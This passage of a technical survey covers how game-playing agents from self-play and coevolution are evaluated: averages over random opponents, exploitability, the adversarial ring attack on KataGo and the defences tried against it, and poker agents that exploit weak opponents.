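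Miconi and Channon's algorithm keeps good agents in the population instead of in a separate archive. Two randomly chosen agents play, and the program removes an agent after its *N*th defeat. An agent that wins half its games lasts for 2*N* games on average, while one that wins 90% lasts for 10*N*. Strong old agents therefore remain as opponents for a long time, and weak ones soon disappear. But even strong agents eventually reach *N* defeats, and the population can then lose the ability to beat them.

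Some developers use old champions only where they need them. Li and colleagues, whose language models write search programs for many games, store every past champion permanently. In games with more than two players, they fill the opposing seats with a mixture of these champions to keep the opponents varied and guard against cycles. FAMOU, the capture-the-flag system, instead adds each new champion to a set of human-written opponents.

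### A history of one lineage's ideas

An archive of old champions contains only strategies that its own lineage has found, however large it grows. *Digital Red Queen* acknowledges this limit of evolving a single lineage and suggests evolving many agents together in future work.

*PillagerBench* (2025) illustrates how narrow one lineage's experience can be. TactiCrafter, a system that uses language models to play team games in Minecraft, played 20 episodes against an identical copy of itself, and every five episodes it also played all the built-in opponents. In one game, Mushroom War, its average result against them improved from 8 points behind to 1.8 behind after 15 episodes. But in another, Dash & Dine, it fell from 3 points ahead to 5.2 behind after 20.

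In Mushroom War, TactiCrafter could improve simply by carrying out its own tasks more efficiently. The developers suggest that opponents' strategies matter much more in Dash & Dine, so the habits TactiCrafter learned by playing itself failed against other opponents. Saving its earlier versions as opponents might not have helped much, because they would all have learned from games against TactiCrafter too. The exact figures are uncertain because the developers repeated each experiment only three times, with one test episode per opponent.

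Drawing the archive from several populations helps with this, as the robot experiment showed, but doesn't guarantee that any of them will find the strategy that matters. One of the ten Generalist predators hunted well against most prey, but one prey champion could defeat it by moving back and forth, which made the predator spin harmlessly in place.

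## How can a player be tested against opponents nobody has chosen?

The predator that spun in place hunted well on average, and a tournament without that one prey would have missed its weakness. Any test with a limited set of opponents carries this risk. Two measures are meant to avoid it by covering every possible opponent. One is an agent's average score against all of them, and the other is its score against the opponent that is worst for it.

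### The average over all strategies

Chong, Tiňo and Yao, in *Measuring Generalization Performance in Co-evolutionary Learning* (2008), define an agent's generalization performance as its expected score against a strategy drawn at random from all the strategies available. If there are *M* strategies and each is equally likely, this is

$$G_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} m(a_i, a_j)$$

The sum can be computed only in very small games. In an iterated Prisoner's Dilemma where players remember just the previous round, there are 32 strategies. Allowing three levels of cooperation instead of two raises the number to 59,049, and four levels raise it to about 17 billion.

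In larger games, the experimenter draws *N* strategies at random and averages the agent's results against them. If scores run from 0 to 1, Chebyshev's inequality limits the chance that this estimate, *Ĝ*, is off by ε or more:

$$P(|\hat G_i - G_i| \ge \varepsilon) \le \frac{1}{4N\varepsilon^2}$$

The experimenter needs 2,000 random opponents to be 95% sure that the error is below 5 percentage points, however many strategies the game has. *Improving Generalization Performance in Co-evolutionary Learning*, a follow-up by Chong, Tiňo and colleagues, reduces this number to about 385 by using the fact that averages of many results are nearly normally distributed.

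By this measure, the best agents in the two-choice Prisoner's Dilemma got worse as they evolved. At the start of evolution, the best agent in the population outscored 52% of all strategies on average, but after 300 generations it outscored only 19%. Once all the agents cooperated with each other, they had the same fitness, so selection no longer favored those that would punish a defector. Many populations drifted toward strategies that always cooperate, which make up an eighth of all strategies and never outscore an opponent.

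Counting wins exaggerates the decline, since TIT FOR TAT never outscores its opponent either. The best agent's average score fell only from 3.06 to 2.81 points per move.

### Why most random opponents are weak

A random opponent here has a randomly drawn strategy, rather than choosing each move at random. In *Improving Coevolution by Random Sampling*, Jaśkowski, Liskowski and colleagues (2013) used the board game Othello, in which players capture pieces by flipping them to their own color. Each agent had 64 weights, one per square. It added up the weights of the squares it held, subtracted those of its opponent's squares, and chose the move that led to the highest total. To create a random opponent, they drew each weight at random from the range −10 to 10.

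An opponent with random weights plays well only if many of those weights happen to be right together. For example, the weights should favor corners over the squares next to them, because a piece in a corner can't be flipped, and taking a square next to an empty corner often lets the other player take the corner. Random weights rank all four corners above all twelve of their neighbors in only one of every 1,820 draws on average.

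Jaśkowski and colleagues created 500,000 random players and tested each in 2,000 games against other random players. None reached 80%, and most were mediocre. The agents they evolved averaged between 80% and 86% on the same measure, so the random sample contained almost no players as strong.

Even when opponents are drawn at random, the experimenter chooses how to represent strategies and which distribution to draw them from. Chong, Tiňo and Yao point out that a different distribution can change which agent ranks first. They also tested agents against stronger opponents, which they found by drawing several very large random samples and keeping the best strategy from each. Their Prisoner's Dilemma agents scored lower against these opponents than against ordinary random strategies.

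### Splitting the average by opponent strength

In their 2012 follow-up, Chong, Tiňo and colleagues also used random opponents for selection, and the resulting agents scored higher against random strategies than coevolved agents did. Jaśkowski and colleagues repeated the comparison with five sets of training opponents. They did 120 runs for each set, with a million games per run.

In the one-population runs, agents played members of their own population. In the two-population runs, they played a second population whose members earned fitness by beating some agents and losing to others. The final agents then played random opponents and the final agents of the other four methods.

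| Training opponents | Score against random opponents | Score against the other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Random only | 86.5% | 47.7% |
| Two populations and random | 86.4% | 51.3% |
| One population and random | 83.6% | 54.9% |
| One population | 80.3% | 50.0% |
| Two populations | 80.0% | 46.2% |

Agents trained only on random opponents had the highest score against random opponents but came fourth in the tournament. To find out why, Jaśkowski and colleagues sorted their 500,000 random players into 100 bins by strength and measured each agent's score against each bin. They call the resulting curve a performance profile.

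Agents trained only on random opponents won about 90% of the points against players who themselves scored 40% against random opponents. Their share of the points fell steeply as the opponents got stronger. Against players who scored more than about 68% against random opponents, agents trained on both one population and random opponents did better.

The average hides this because it weights each bin by the number of random players in it. If *w*_b is the share of players in bin *b* and *g*_b is the agent's score against them, then

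$$G = \sum_b w_b\, g_b$$

As with a large archive of old champions, selecting agents by such an average can favor a change that helps slightly against most opponents but hurts badly against a few. Here those few are the strong players, whom an agent would meet in a tournament.

A profile of random players cannot show how agents do against opponents as strong as themselves, because the sample contains hardly any. Jaśkowski and colleagues explain the tournament result by extending the curves beyond the data. This is reasonable given how steadily the curves diverge, but the tournament also favored coevolution in another way, since all four rival teams had trained at least partly against coevolved opponents. A better way of representing strategies could also produce agents that beat nearly every random player, which would leave the profile flat.

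Adding random opponents improved both kinds of coevolution in both tests, although most of those opponents were too weak to challenge the evolving agents. Jaśkowski and colleagues suspect the random opponents prevented forgetting, but they did not test this.

### Exploitability

The second measure replaces the average with the worst case. An agent's exploitability is how much more the best possible counter-strategy scores against it than perfect play would allow. In a two-player zero-sum game,

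$$\varepsilon(a) = \max_b\, m(b, a) - v$$

where *b* ranges over all possible opponents and *v* is what the opponent would score if both sides played perfectly. If the game is even, *v* is one half. An equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero, because no opponent can do better against it than *v*.

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses Rock 40% of the time, and Paper and Scissors 30% each. The best reply is to play Paper every round, which wins 40% of rounds and draws 30%, for a score of 0.55 if a draw counts as half a win. The player's exploitability is 0.05, the amount by which that score exceeds an even 0.5. A player that always chooses Rock has an exploitability of 0.5, the maximum.

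A computer can compute the exact best reply in a small game such as Leduc Hold'em, a form of poker with six cards and 936 situations that the players can tell apart. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so researchers approximate the best reply by freezing the agent and training a new one solely to beat it.

Any attacker *b* gives a lower bound, since the best possible opponent does at least as well:

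$$\varepsilon(a) \ge m(b, a) - v$$

If the attacker wins 90% of an even game, the exploitability is at least 0.4. If the attacker wins only 45%, the experimenter has learned almost nothing, because a longer or better search might have found a stronger attack.

Training an attacker can take a lot of computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes a method called MADRID that takes less. It searches for game settings in which the agent plays badly, instead of training an attacker.

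### A weak player that beats a superhuman one

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by self-play and combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Users set the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move.

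The attackers trained much as KataGo had, but they played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from their own moves. An attacker's search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Wang and colleagues could run that network on any position but did not use its internal weights. They started training against early versions of KataGo that did not search, and switched to a stronger opponent whenever the attacker's win rate passed a threshold.

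The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games. So they trained another attacker against the repaired program, which lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. This trick also worked on KataGo without the repair.

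| KataGo's search per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players with 4,096 visits. The last two win rates have standard errors of 5 to 6 points, so extra search clearly helped KataGo but did not remove the weakness. At 10 million visits, KataGo takes over an hour per move on a fast home computer.

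The attacker is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. A search aimed at one particular opponent can therefore find a circle among players of very different strength, and this search took only 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Such circles may well be rare among ordinary Go players, as the spinning-top picture suggests.

A person can use the trick without the attacker's precise calculations. A Go expert on the team learned it from the game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

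### Why the ratings had missed it

In self-play, KataGo's opponents also wrongly evaluated a ring of stones as safe. They therefore had no reason to try to capture one, so the position rarely came up and the network never learned that it was dangerous. Ratings from games among KataGo's own versions would miss the problem for the same reason. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before it lost the ring, often until one move before.

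Testing KataGo against other strong programs would not have helped much, because they had similar training and many had the same weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. People later used the same trick to beat both programs and several others. Human players had practiced against KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

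Even if the panel had included the attacker, an average could have hidden KataGo's losses to it. If KataGo wins 99% of its games against each of 99 opponents and 3% against the attacker, its average is still 98%. Random strategies would be no better as a test, since hardly any would build the trap by accident.

### Repairing KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a version of KataGo using only 32 visits. But after further training, the attacker won 47% of its games against the same version at 4,096 visits.

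Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained new attackers against two later versions of KataGo and tried two other defenses. In the first, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo to beat the latest attacker and training the attacker to beat the new KataGo. In the second, they built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case KataGo's type of network caused the weakness. *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary of the work, reports another result for the December 2023 version.

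| Defense | Visits | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 version | 65,536 | 27% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these attackers used some version of the ring. Another attacker used an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of its games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits.

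The table's win rates don't rank the defenses, because each also depends on how good the attacker was. The May 2024 version had trained on more kinds of attack than the December 2023 version, yet it lost twice as often at 65,536 visits. It may have become easier to beat, or the later search for an attacker may have found a better one.

The nine-round contest gives a clearer example of a misleading lower bound. The attackers from rounds five, six and eight did fairly poorly against the versions of KataGo they had trained to beat, which made those versions look safe. The attacker from round nine then beat all of those versions, even when they used a lot of search.

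The defenses did make attacks harder. One attacker from outside the contest won 81% of its games against the final defender at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. In each round, KataGo quickly learned to beat the latest attacker, and the final version beat all the earlier attackers. But it didn't learn a general rule about rings that would protect it from the next variation. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them, which limited how many variations KataGo could practice on.

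Changing the network did not help, so Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. They suggest that training against a varied population might expose and remove such tricks, but they have not tried it.

### Beating weak players and staying safe

An agent with low exploitability may not be the best choice against weak opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium player plays each move a third of the time.

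| Player | vs always Rock | vs always Paper | vs always Scissors | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always Paper | 100% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |

The equilibrium player and the player that always plays Paper have the same average score against the three opponents. The equilibrium player has the better worst case, but the Paper player is the better choice for anyone who expects to meet an opponent that always plays Rock.

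A player can also compromise by choosing Paper with probability *w* and otherwise playing the equilibrium strategy. It then scores ½ + *w*/2 against Rock and ½ − *w*/2 against Scissors, so its exploitability rises by as much as its score against Rock.

In poker, an equilibrium player does profit from some of its opponent's mistakes, such as folding a good hand, without changing its own play. Even so, it wins much less than it could. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained an agent to notice an opponent's habits from earlier hands and exploit them. It practiced against earlier versions of itself and against simple programs with exaggerated habits, such as raising almost every time. These are the average winnings in Leduc Hold'em, in big blinds (the standard unit of betting) per hand.

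| Player | Weak opponents from training | Held-out weak opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible reply to each opponent | 1.53 | 1.92 |
| AlphaExploitem | 1.10 | 1.16 |
| AlphaExploitem without the record of earlier hands | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Equilibrium player | 0.41 | 0.53 |

AlphaExploitem won more than twice as much as the equilibrium player against both groups, and about half of its winnings depended on remembering earlier hands. The held-out opponents were mostly variations on the training styles, such as a slightly less aggressive version of the constant raiser, so the agent may do worse against players with unfamiliar styles.

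In *StratFormer*, Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026) tried to control the trade-off directly in the same game. They trained their agent to imitate a mixture of equilibrium play and the best reply to its current opponent. The weight on equilibrium play was 35% against an equilibrium opponent and fell to zero against opponents with an exploitability of 0.40 or more.

StratFormer won an average of 0.106 big blinds per hand more than an equilibrium player did on the same deals against twelve held-out opponents. Nearly two-thirds of the total gain came from one wildly aggressive opponent, against which it won 0.821 more. It did worse than the equilibrium player against four of the twelve, and was 0.171 behind against one that calls too often. Caen and colleagues suspect that it bluffed too much against an opponent that rarely folds.

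Changing the weight on equilibrium play moved the results in the expected direction. With no weight, the average gain was about the same, but the agent lost 0.10 per hand to the equilibrium player instead of 0.05. With a constant weight of 50%, it roughly broke even against the equilibrium player but no longer gained from weak opponents. These variants played only 1,500 hands per opponent, so the exact figures are uncertain.

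Both poker studies tested their agents' safety by playing them against an equilibrium player. AlphaExploitem came close to breaking even, and Caen and colleagues describe StratFormer's small loss as near-equilibrium safety. But a player can break even against an equilibrium opponent and still be easy to exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, always choosing Paper scores 50% against the equilibrium player, although it is as exploitable as a strategy can be.

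Neither study reports the exploitability of its own agent. An agent that adapts also gives opponents a new way to attack it, because they can play badly for a while until it expects them to continue, and then switch. An attacker trained against the frozen agent, as was done with KataGo, could look for this trick, but it would have to plan over many hands instead of treating each hand as a separate game.
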